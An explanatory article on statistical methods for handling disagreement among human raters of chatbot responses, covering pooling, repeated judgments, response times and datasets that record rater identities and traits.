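1. **Multilevel regression.** The analyst divides people into cells, such as women under 35 in Ohio, and models how answers vary with age, sex, state and other traits. Cells with few respondents borrow information from similar cells.
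2. **Poststratification.** The analyst averages the cells' estimates, weighting each cell by its size in the target population instead of in the survey.

Suppose 80% of a developer's raters are under 35 but only 40% of its users are. Raters under 35 choose concise answers 70% of the time, and older raters do so 45% of the time. The pooled share is 65% if everyone makes the same number of choices. Weighting by the ages of the users gives

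0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45% = 55%

The age-weighted figure is right for users only if raters resemble users of the same age. If young contractors like brevity because they are paid per task, weighting by age won't remove that bias.

Research on income and voting in the United States shows how individual answers can separate patterns that group totals combine. In the presidential elections of the early 2000s, Democrats tended to win rich states such as Connecticut, and Republicans poor ones such as Mississippi. State totals could suggest that rich people preferred Democrats. To examine this, the statistician Andrew Gelman and his coauthors used a multilevel regression on survey answers in *Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* (2007), giving each state its own baseline of Republican support and its own relationship between income and voting.

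Rich people were generally more likely than poor people in the same state to vote Republican. The relationship was strong in poor states but weak in rich ones such as Connecticut. The regression separated three things that state totals combine: how rich and poor people in the same state differed, how people with the same income differed between states, and how strongly income was related to voting in each state. It couldn't show why the states differed. Living in Connecticut might change people's politics, or people with certain politics might choose to live there.

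A developer could analyze group-labeled choices in the same way. If raters at companies with many programmers choose concise answers more often, the developer could use the labels to tell whether programmers prefer concise answers more than their colleagues do or everyone at those companies shares the preference.

Elections offer a way to test MRP. Before the UK's 2017 general election, the polling company YouGov used about 50,000 interviews from one week, roughly 80 per constituency, to estimate the vote in each constituency. It forecast 302 seats for the Conservatives and 269 for Labour. They won 317 and 262, and the model picked the winner in 93% of constituencies. It did less well in 2019, when its central forecast for the Conservatives was 339 seats and they won 365. Age, education and past votes predict British voting well, and the census and earlier elections show how common each combination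 of these is. Developers may not know which traits predict preferences about chatbot answers, or how common those traits are among their users.

### Estimating one rater's preference

A rater who chooses concise answers 60% of the time will choose them in four comparisons out of four about 13% of the time, so four such choices alone can't show that a rater always prefers concise answers. Partial pooling accounts for this by combining the rater's own record with the average of the other raters.

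Suppose raters' rates of choosing concise answers follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a rater chose concise answers k times out of n, the estimate of that rater's rate is

(3 + k) / (5 + n)

The population average acts as five extra choices added to each rater's own, three of them for the concise response. The rater who chose the concise response 4 times out of 4 gets an estimate of 7/9, or 0.78, and the one who chose it 60 times out of 60 gets 63/65, or 0.97. The more choices a rater has made, the less the population average affects the estimate.

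Even 0.78 is uncertain. The model puts a 95% probability on the first rater's rate being between 0.47 and 0.97.

Partial pooling reduces the typical error across many raters, but it can hide unusual raters. If someone chooses concise answers only 10% of the time, the estimate of that rate after four comparisons would average 38%. A developer looking for dissenters would underestimate how far this person's preferences are from the average.

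### When the prior decides everything

How strongly an estimate moves toward the average depends on how much raters differ. If they are nearly identical, four concise choices are probably luck. If most raters almost always choose the same way, four are strong evidence. Each distribution in this table has an average of 0.6:

| Assumed distribution of raters' rates | Estimate after 4 of 4 | Estimate after 60 of 60 |
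|---|---|---|
| Beta(30,20): raters are much alike | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Beta(3,2): raters differ moderately | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Beta(0.3,0.2): most rates are near 0 or 1 | 0.96 | Over 0.99 |

Anonymous data can't show which distribution is right if each rater made only one choice. A randomly drawn rater chooses the concise answer with a probability equal to the population's average rate. If that average is 0.6, the probability of observing k concise choices from n raters, in a given order, is

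0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k)

This formula doesn't include the spread of the distribution, so every distribution with an average of 0.6 has the same likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data. The likelihood is the same whether every rater chooses concise answers 60% of the time or 60% of raters always choose them and the rest never do.

A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate of the spread, with an interval around it. But if the analyst's priors for the average and the spread are independent, that estimate will be exactly the same before and after the model is fitted to one choice from each of a million raters. The prior alone then determines how far the model moves an individual's estimate toward the average.

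King's model can estimate the spread between batches because each batch total combines many choices. That spread is how much a group's average varies from batch to batch, not how much the group's members differ within a batch.

### What two linked choices change

Linking two choices by each rater makes the spread visible. If a rater has the same chance of choosing the concise answer in both comparisons, and the choices are otherwise independent, then

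share who choose concise answers twice = average² + variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Three populations that are indistinguishable from single choices now give different results:

| Population | Chose concise, single choice | Chose concise twice | Estimated rate after one concise choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has a rate of 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| Rates follow Beta(3,2) | 60% | 40% | 67% |
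| 60% always choose concise, 40% never do | 60% | 60% | 100% |

Two choices from each of 1,000 raters drawn from the Beta(3,2) population would be enough to estimate the population's variance, which is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.008.

Two choices per rater determine the average and the variance, but not the shape of the distribution. Suppose half the raters have a rate of 0.40 and half have a rate of 0.80. The average and variance are the same as for Beta(3,2), and a rater with 4 out of 4 has an estimated rate of 0.78 under both distributions. But after 60 out of 60, the estimate is 0.97 under Beta(3,2) and 0.80 in this population, because nobody in it has a higher rate. Each extra linked choice per rater determines one more feature of the shape. For example, a third choice determines how lopsided it is.

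The calculation also requires the two comparisons to measure the same preference. If one involves a coding question and the other a poem, people may want a short answer to one and a long answer to the other. Their preferences would then seem less consistent than they are.

### Hierarchical Bradley–Terry models

A hierarchical Bradley–Terry model extends partial pooling to response scores. Each rater's score for a response has three parts:

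rater's score = average score + group effect + rater effect

The probability that a rater chooses one response over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. Group effects and rater effects each follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and the model estimates the width of each distribution. The narrower the distribution, the closer together the individual estimates stay.

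Group and rater effects must vary between responses, because anything that raises all of a rater's scores equally cancels out when responses are compared. Datasets usually contain different responses for each prompt, so analysts often need to model features such as length instead of individual responses. Each rater's weight for length is then the sum of the population's average weight, a group effect and a rater effect.

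Suppose the average weight on conciseness in a rater's group is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between members, and the estimate from the rater's own choices alone is 1.5. After roughly seven comparisons between a concise answer and a detailed one, that estimate would have a standard error of 1, and the partially pooled estimate would be 0.7. After about 110 such comparisons, the standard error would be around 0.25 and the partially pooled estimate would be 1.3.

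Estimating group effects directly requires group labels, and estimating rater effects requires rater IDs with at least two choices per person. Separating the two also requires several raters per group. If only one rater comes from Brazil, the data can't separate Brazilian preferences from that person's own. With ten Brazilian raters whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average weight for Brazilian raters in general would be at least about 0.16, even if each of the ten made a million comparisons.

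Fitting such a model to anonymous choices again leaves the spread of raters' values undetermined. If every rater values A above B by 1 unit, A wins 73% of comparisons. A also wins about 73% if raters value it 1.6 units more on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across raters. A prior that favors large rater effects would therefore increase both the estimated average gap between the responses and the estimated disagreement among raters. As with hidden types, data on many pairs can narrow the possibilities, but only if the assumed formulas are accurate.

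### Checking how much the posterior repeats the prior

The posterior is the distribution of an estimate after the model is fitted to the data. An analyst can check how much it depends on the prior by refitting the model with the prior's expected variation between raters halved, then doubled. If a rater's estimate barely moves, the data largely determine it. If it moves from 0.63 to 0.96, as in the earlier table for a rater with four choices, reporting any single figure would be misleading.

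The analyst can also calculate

1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

In the Beta(3,2) example, the posterior variance is 57% smaller than the prior variance after 4 concise choices out of 4, and 99% smaller after 60 out of 60. The variance doesn't shrink at all for the spread between raters when it is estimated from single anonymous choices with independent priors. A large reduction doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because an incorrect model can also produce a narrow posterior. For batch data, it helps to compare the posterior with the Duncan–Davis bounds. If the bounds are 20% to 100% and the posterior runs from 70% to 80%, the extra precision comes from the other batches and the assumption that they are similar.

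Simulation can test whether a model's uncertainty estimates are realistic. The analyst generates data from known values, fits the model and records where each true value ranks among draws from the posterior. If the estimates are realistic, every rank should be about equally common over many simulations. Data for Progress' *Putting Ecological Inference to the Test, Part 1* applied this check to voting data. The ranks were close to equally common for a standard model fitted to individual votes, but not for an ecological inference model.

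If the dataset has rater IDs, the most direct test of the individual estimates is to hold back some of each rater's choices, predict them from the rest, and compare these predictions with ones that use only the rater's group average. If the individual estimates predict no better, the model has not yet captured useful differences among that group's members.

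## Extra signals that separate disagreement from noise

Single anonymous choices can't show how much raters differ, so a developer who wants to know has to record something more. Suppose raters split evenly between responses A and B. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Every rater is unsure and would choose A half the time.
- Half the raters always choose A, and the other half always choose B.
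- Nobody has a preference, and raters pick a response only because the interface makes them.

How a developer should respond to a split among raters depends on its cause. If raters are unsure, the split is noise, and there is nothing to personalize. If they are firmly divided, the developer might give different users different answers. If nobody has a preference, the developer may need to ask a better question.

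### What forced choices leave open

Saravanan and colleagues describe each comparison with three numbers:

- μ is the average lean. It runs from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A, so the pooled share for A is (1 + μ) / 2.
- α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if raters could decline to choose.
- τ is the lasting disagreement. Each rater has a lean, which is their chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B, and τ is the variance of these leans.

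Anonymous forced choices determine μ, but they only limit the other two:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limits arise because a rater who would decline 40% of the time can't have a lean beyond 0.6 in either direction. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits is possible. When the pooled share is 50%, μ is 0, so α and τ can be any two nonnegative numbers that add up to 1 or less. These pairs form a triangle whose corners are the three explanations above. Both numbers are 0 if everyone is unsure, τ is 1 if raters are firmly split, and α is 1 if nobody has a preference.

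| Pooled share for A | Largest possible α | Largest possible τ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Contested comparisons are again the hardest to interpret, however many anonymous choices the developer collects.

The limits assume that raters with no preference pick A or B with equal probability. If they favor one response, even the direction of the average lean can be wrong. Suppose A is always shown on the left, 70% of raters have no preference and always click the left response, and the other 30% prefer B. The pooled share for A is then 70%, although everyone with a preference prefers B. Showing the responses in random order fixes this problem, but it won't help if raters with no preference always pick the longer response.

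### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose two different raters disagree about A and B 50% of the time, and a rater who answers the same question twice changes their answer 20% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = τ / 2

so τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. Random wavering adds to both kinds of disagreement, and subtracting one from the other removes it. This is the previous section's calculation for two linked choices in another form, since τ is four times the variance of raters' choice rates.

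As before, two answers per rater don't determine the shape of the distribution. With a τ of 0.6, half the raters might choose A 89% of the time and the other half 11% of the time, or 60% of raters might have firm preferences, split evenly between the two options, while the other 40% choose at random. Telling these two populations apart takes four answers per rater.

If the pooled share is already well known, 100 raters who each answer twice are enough to estimate a τ of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.08. Few developers could afford that for every comparison, but the formula also holds for averages. If each comparison gets two judgments from one rater and one from another, the average gap between how often different raters disagree and how often a rater disagrees with themselves gives the average τ for the whole dataset.

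The method assumes that only lasting preferences link a rater's first and second answers. But raters who remember their first answer may repeat it. Suppose nobody has a preference, but half of the raters remember their first answer and give it again. Raters then contradict themselves 25% of the time instead of 50%, and the formula returns a τ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.

Raters are less likely to repeat a remembered answer if there is a delay before they judge the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants favored the same response after three days in 68% of 75 comparisons, so they can't all have been copying their earlier answers. But a long delay gives people time to change their minds, which makes lasting disagreement look smaller.

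Another precaution is to change the order of the responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined a substantial delay with reversed order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Those raters judged how similar two responses were, and such judgments may be more stable than preferences. For preferences, randomizing the order each time is safer than reversing it, because a rater who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves every time the order is reversed, which biases τ downward.

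Even a correct τ doesn't show why raters disagree. Saravanan and colleagues point out that τ includes lasting differences in how people interpret the task, such as what they take "helpful" to mean.

### Letting raters decline to choose

A "no preference" button measures α directly. If 30% of raters choose A, 30% choose B and 40% press the button, α is 0.4 and μ is 0.

The button alone doesn't reveal τ, because the same 40% of raters might always press it or every rater might press it 40% of the time. Combining it with repeated questions can distinguish these cases. If α is 0.4 and the pooled share is 50%, τ can't exceed 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 only if every rater always gives the same answer. A developer who measured an α of 0.4 and a τ of 0.6 would know that 30% of raters firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B and 40% have no preference.

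Saravanan and colleagues tested the combination of repeats and the button on 360 simulated comparisons. A third had little of either α or τ, a third had substantial lasting disagreement, and a third had many raters with no preference. All three sets had the same pooled shares, and sorting comparisons into sets from anonymous choices was no more accurate than guessing. Repeats identified the lasting disagreement and the button identified the missing preferences, but only both together reliably identified all three sets.

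The simulation used at most 64 repeats and 64 answers with the button per comparison. The paper's formula would require about 20,000 of each to guarantee a 95% chance of classifying all 360 comparisons correctly, though such guarantees usually greatly overestimate the number needed. The data came from the same model as the proofs, so the test confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about real raters.

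Real raters might not use the button as the model assumes. Someone with a slight preference may press it, and someone who earns a fixed fee per comparison may press it to save effort. Some raters may avoid it because they worry about looking careless. The measured α would then depend partly on the instructions and the pay.

A single button for not choosing also combines different reasons. Two summaries might be equally good, or one might be more accurate and the other easier to read, with no obvious way to weigh accuracy against readability. Saravanan and colleagues prove that one button reveals only the combined total for both reasons, while separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" reveal how common each answer is.

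If raters can answer "no preference" both times they see a comparison, the developer can also learn whether some raters do so more often than others and whether those raters lean toward A or B. If they tend to prefer A, discarding the "no preference" answers would give A's supporters too little influence.

### Linking two choices by an unnamed rater

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice. Each entry in the dataset contains two choices, possibly about different prompts, that came from the same unnamed rater. A model learns to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. The analyst then applies that model to the same pair twice to estimate how often a rater would choose A both times, which gives

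variance of utility differences ≈ (chance of choosing A twice − pooled share²) / slope²

The numerator is the variance of raters' choice rates. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average utility difference converts it into a variance of utilities. The formula is a first-order approximation because it treats the curve as a straight line near the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method in a broad class, including most standard ways of fitting models, can reliably estimate this variance from anonymous choices.

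The variance helps correct the bias in standard training. If f is the logistic function and d is the average utility difference, then

pooled share ≈ f(d) + ½ × f″(d) × variance

where f″ is the curvature of f. Suppose raters value A above B by 1.5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so A wins about 78% of comparisons. Ignoring the disagreement would predict 82%, and the corrected formula predicts 77%. The correction is less reliable when raters differ more. With an average of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 2, A wins 73% of comparisons, while the uncorrected formula predicts 83% and the corrected one 65%.

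The paper reports a small simulation of the correction with 40 possible responses and three types of rater. Direct preference optimization favored a compromise between the types, although other responses had higher average utility. The corrected version favored the responses with higher average utility. Increasing the correction beyond its theoretically recommended strength worked even better, so developers may need to find the right strength by trial and error.

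Because raters don't see the same pair twice, they can't copy a remembered answer. But the model then has to infer how consistently people would judge a repeated pair from how their choices on different pairs correlate. If it generalizes badly, the estimated variance will be wrong.

### Using only unanimous judgments

With more information about raters, it is possible to learn average utility without an approximation. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* considers a dataset in which one rater of each type judges every comparison. The types are equally common, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. The method keeps a comparison only if all the types agree. Among these comparisons,

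log odds that the types all choose A rather than B = number of types × average utility difference

This works because the chance that everyone chooses A is the product of the types' separate chances. Dividing it by the chance that everyone chooses B gives the product of the types' odds of choosing A. The logarithm of each type's odds is its utility difference.

In the earlier summary-length example, the three types' utility differences between long and medium summaries are 3, −1 and −1. These sum to 1, so when all three types agree, they choose the long summary about 73% of the time. The unanimous judgments therefore put the two lengths in the right order, unlike the pooled choices, but all three types agree on only about 9% of these comparisons.

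The method needs the right training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. The paper's loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it leads to the chatbot with the highest average utility, but it wastes data because it ignores every disagreement. The paper proves that this waste is unavoidable for losses of this kind when there are more than three types. Developers can avoid it by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but that takes more computing power and storage.

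The paper tested the consensus loss on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, after replacing the original choices with those of three simulated types of rater. One type preferred long texts, one short and one medium. The table shows how often the trained models ranked two responses in the same order as the true average utility.

| | Anonymous choices | Unanimous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
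| Chatbot trained directly on choices | 67.4% | 71.7% |

This comparison leaves out most of the cost. For each pair of responses, the researchers redrew the three types' choices until all three agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. Real raters would probably not change their answers so readily, so a developer would have to pay for many judgments the method can't use. The researchers also knew the simulated types in advance, whereas a developer would have to decide which types matter and find someone to represent each.

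### What response times add

Raters often decide faster when their preference is strong, so response times contain information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone does not. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate average utility when each rater makes only one anonymous choice, which is impossible in general from the choices alone.

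Methods that use response times rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision-making in psychology. While a rater considers two responses, A and B, evidence builds up in a random walk that starts at zero. The walk's drift equals the difference in utility, so it drifts toward A if the rater values A more. The rater chooses A when the evidence reaches a threshold b, or B when it reaches −b. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

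The next table uses a threshold of ½, which makes the choice rates match the Bradley–Terry formula used so far.

| How much more the rater values A | Chance of choosing A | Average time, compared with a rater who has no preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

A lead of 10 and a lead of 100 produce nearly the same choices but different response times. In the summary example, the raters who strongly prefer long summaries to medium ones would take about 60% as long as undecided raters, while the others would take 92% as long.

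To use this information, Echenique and colleagues give each choice a score that depends on its speed, positive if the rater chose A and negative if the rater chose B. At a threshold of ½, a choice that takes a fifth of an undecided rater's average time scores 8, one that takes the average time scores 0.3, and one that takes twice as long scores 0.01. They design the scores so that the expected value equals the rater's utility difference, whatever that difference is. Averaging the scores over many raters therefore gives the average utility difference in the population.

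The threshold is unknown, but it is possible to estimate it from how rare very fast choices are. As λ increases,

−log(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ)

approaches b, where t is the response time. The average depends mostly on the fastest choices, which become rarer as the threshold rises. Echenique and colleagues combine two values of λ to reduce the error.

To handle comparisons between many different responses, they assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and use the scores to estimate the average weights. With enough data, a developer could then find the response with the highest average utility. Using the scores this way removes the worst-case losses that Gölz and colleagues found for methods that use only choices.

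The method doesn't recover any individual's preferences. About 1 in 20 raters with no preference would, by chance, decide fast enough to score 8 units or more in one direction. Such errors cancel out over a large population, but one choice and its response time are weak evidence of that rater's preference.

### Tests of the response-time method

In simulations with up to 10 million choices, the response-time method's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the standard Bradley–Terry fit's error leveled off because more data couldn't remove its bias. Results were only moderately worse when the threshold was estimated rather than known. The simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so conditions were ideal for the method.

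Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices about money by 98 people, which Amasino and colleagues published in 2019. Participants chose between a smaller amount that day and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. Echenique and colleagues fitted each person's preferences separately and averaged them to get a target. They then tried to recover the target's direction from samples that didn't identify the participants.

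With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the target was about 0.998 for the response-time method and 0.993 to 0.994 for the standard fit, where 1 is a perfect match. The response-time method reduced the angular error from between 6° and 7° to less than 4°, which is a real improvement, but the standard fit was already close. The task also had only two features, the amount of money and the delay, which participants could take in at a glance.

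Other researchers have used response times to train reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats them as a signal of preference strength but discusses complications in that relationship. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to unfamiliar raters from examples of their choices alone, and shows that adding response times solves this problem. Its proof assumes a fixed threshold and several raters with the same preferences.

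### Reading time and cautious raters

Chatbot responses take much longer to read than an offer of $10. A rater who reads 250 words per minute needs 2.4 minutes to read two 300-word answers, while one who reads 200 words per minute needs 3 minutes. That 36-second gap reflects only reading speed, and it could easily be larger than the differences in response time caused by strength of preference.

If every choice includes the same reading time, Echenique and colleagues can estimate that time and subtract it. They need a different formula for the threshold, because the original estimate would grow without limit. They leave reading times that vary between raters to future work.

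They also suggest handling long responses by adding a feature that affects the drift. But the drift determines which response raters choose as well as how long they take, so such a feature can't represent text that slows raters down without changing their choices. It might be better to have raters read both responses first and start timing when the choice buttons appear, although some would decide while reading.

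Differences in caution also cause problems, because the method assumes that all raters have the same threshold. That assumption is also what allows it to compare utilities between people. If thresholds vary, the method's estimate approaches the lowest one in the population. Suppose the lowest threshold is ½ and some cautious raters have a threshold of 1. A cautious rater who values A above B by 1 unit would then get an average score of only about 0.12. The method would score cautious raters as if they were indifferent, and the least cautious raters would have too much influence on the result.

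One choice per rater isn't enough to estimate each person's threshold. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate threshold for each recorded category, such as a type of task or a version of the interface. This helps only if raters within a category are about equally cautious.

Response times are easy to collect, but Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include them. Some developers may be able to recover them from old logs. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that time stamps reveal response times even in experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

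### Comparing the signals

The privacy costs in this table assume that the developer stores only what each method needs.

| Signal | What it recovers | Main assumption | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question asked twice | Lasting disagreement on a pair | Raters don't copy their first answer or change their minds | Low: links two answers, with no lasting rater ID |
| "No preference" button | Share of answers with no strict preference | Raters press it only when they have no preference | None beyond the answer itself |
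| Two choices linked to one unnamed rater | Approximate variance of utility differences | Raters don't differ too much, and the model generalizes between pairs | Low to moderate: may link opinions on two topics |
| One judgment from each type of rater | Average utility across types | The types are known, equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model | High: someone must know each rater's type |
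| Response time | Average utility in the population | Raters share one threshold, and reading time is fixed | Low: needs durations but no identities |

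## What datasets with rater identities show about groups and individuals

A few public datasets record a code for each rater, along with traits such as age and country, so researchers can check what pooling hides. Groups in these datasets sometimes differ clearly on average, but a rater's earlier judgments usually predict the next one much better than demographic traits do. Some raters also contradict their earlier judgments.

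### Who the raters were and what they judged

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the UK and US populations. Participants talked to language models about topics of their choice and scored up to four responses at a time. They also completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot.

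Raters for *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) judged safety instead of choosing between responses. They rated conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of the dataset's two parts, every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from the groups having seen different conversations. The larger part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

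Community Alignment is the largest of the three datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India pick the best of four responses. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare raters on the same question.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments by each rater | Traits recorded |
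|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 comparisons | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, country and others |
| DICES, smaller set | 104, after removing 19 for poor work | All 350 conversations | Age group, gender, race or ethnicity |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 comparisons | Age, gender, ethnicity, country |

Even with rater IDs, a dataset can't show a preference for a kind of response that no rater was offered. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses to everyday prompts in the usual way, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 language models. Asking the models for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the average to 60%, so they used that approach to build the Community Alignment dataset.

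### Demographic traits against individual records

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether people's traits help predict which online comments they will label toxic. The ecological fallacy, which Robinson warned about, is inferring facts about individuals from group figures. The data came from 5,002 Americans who had each labeled about 22 comments. In the basic model, a shared language model processed each comment, and a separate final layer for each rater predicted that person's label.

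The researchers then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned raters to random groups of the same sizes. The real groups didn't significantly improve predictions over either the basic model or the random groups. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the scores for women were 62.23 with the basic model, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups.

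Traits may still matter, because the basic model had already learned each rater's habits, including any they shared with their group. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) separated information about traits from information about individual raters. It trained a language model on ratings by 2,614 Americans from five datasets, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's traits (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID, or both.

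For raters in the training data, traits improved predictions a little and IDs improved them much more. Adding traits to IDs made no substantial difference. For raters not in the training data, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

Traits had helped the model predict familiar raters' choices mainly when nobody else had the same combination. The model was using the combination as a substitute for an ID, so removing IDs from a dataset may not stop someone from linking a person's choices if the dataset still lists several traits.

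The evidence against traits has limits. The safety data came from only 104 people, so the model had few examples of each combination of traits to learn from. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and coauthors in which adding traits improved predictions compared with using the text alone, and adding IDs made them worse.

### How a reliable group difference can predict little

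Suppose 1,000 raters from each of two groups choose between a formal and a casual answer. In group 1, 55% choose the formal answer, and in group 2, 45% do. The gap of 10 percentage points is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But guessing each rater's choice from their group would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, because only 1% of the variance in choices lies between the groups. With more raters, we could measure the gap more precisely, but the guesses would be no more accurate.

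Now suppose each rater would repeat their choice 80% of the time. One earlier choice then predicts the next with 80% accuracy. Knowing the rater's group as well wouldn't change any of the guesses, because even in group 2, someone who chose the formal answer once would probably choose it again. This could explain why traits added so little once a model had rater IDs.

The group difference still matters if a developer has to give everyone in a group the same answer. The formal answer is the better choice for group 1 and the casual one for group 2, although 45% of each group would prefer the other answer.

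### Evidence that groups do differ

Some real differences are much larger. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a DICES conversation in which a chatbot replied cheerfully to a message about looking for "the lynching tree." Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Even here, guessing that every Black rater called it unsafe and no White rater did would be right for 32 of the 48 raters, or 67%. Race accounts for about 11% of the variance in whether raters called it unsafe.

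Homan and colleagues also fitted multilevel models to about 101,000 ratings by 252 people. A model with separate baselines for each rater and each conversation explained 58.8% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%, probably because the raters' baselines already captured most of what those traits could explain.

In the second model, the traits and the collection phase together accounted for 28.1% of the variance. The largest differences were between phases, which used different raters and partly different conversations, so this figure is not the share due to demographics. Combinations of traits had clearer effects than race or gender alone. For example, the estimates suggest that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe.

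*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined which tweets people label sexist. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographic traits and everything else. Yet the odds that a Black rater would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White rater. If White raters had a 20% chance of labeling a tweet sexist, Black raters would have a 58% chance. The two findings are compatible if most tweets are clear cases, because when nearly everyone agrees on a tweet, even a large difference in odds barely changes the chance that a rater will label it sexist.

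The 92% figure measures how much tweets differ from one another, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement about a given tweet is between groups. To measure that, a developer should compare raters on the same item, as in the lynching example.

People within each country also vary widely. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between responses written to reflect different values. Their choices gave them one score from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular) and another for whether they favored responses that stressed security or self-expression. Most people in each country were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned in each direction.

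Some of that spread is due to chance. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts counted toward these two scores, so each score rested on about seven choices if the prompts were split evenly between them. If people had picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

### What group labels are useful for

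Raters' traits can be poor predictors of individual choices and still matter when developers decide whom to ask. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM data to simulate small panels, each choosing one language model for everyone. The US sample as a whole tended to rate the models chosen by panels of 100 White Americans higher than those chosen by representative panels of 100. Non-White participants, however, were worse off with the White panels' choices, which the overall average would not show.

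The ranking of models also changed with participants' location. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of this variation may be chance. Even the most popular model's response would have been rated highest by only 45% of American participants if each had seen it beside responses from three randomly chosen models.

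Group labels also help reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two equally large groups, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. They recommend using traits to define and check the population a model should represent, without assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike.

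### Learning one rater's preferences

If a dataset has rater IDs, a developer can train a personal reward model. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) score each response by a weighted sum of its features, as in the linear reward models described earlier. All raters share the same features, but each has their own weights. Like partial pooling, this method uses other people's choices to learn about an individual, but it uses them to learn the features rather than to compute an average that the individual's estimate moves toward.

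1. Train on many raters' choices, adjusting the features and every rater's weights together.
2. When a new rater arrives, keep the features fixed and collect a few choices.
3. Fit only the new rater's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

The raters never have to explain their tastes, and the developer doesn't have to choose the features.

Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful features from the raters' choices. With 10 choices from each of 500 new raters, it predicted their other choices correctly about 70% of the time. It adapted well with 30 choices per rater, and further choices helped only slightly.

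The advantage of a personalized model over a pooled one depends on how much raters disagree. If raters are equally likely to like or dislike each property, any set of preferences is as common as its opposite, so a pooled model can't average better than 50% accuracy on new raters. As raters become more alike, the pooled model improves and personalization helps less.

Pooling also affected what the model learned about the responses. The researchers took a reward model trained without rater IDs and refitted its final layer to each new rater's 10 choices. The refitted model did no better than the original. The features it learned for predicting the average rater were apparently of little use for describing how raters differ, so a developer may not be able to pool the data first and personalize later.

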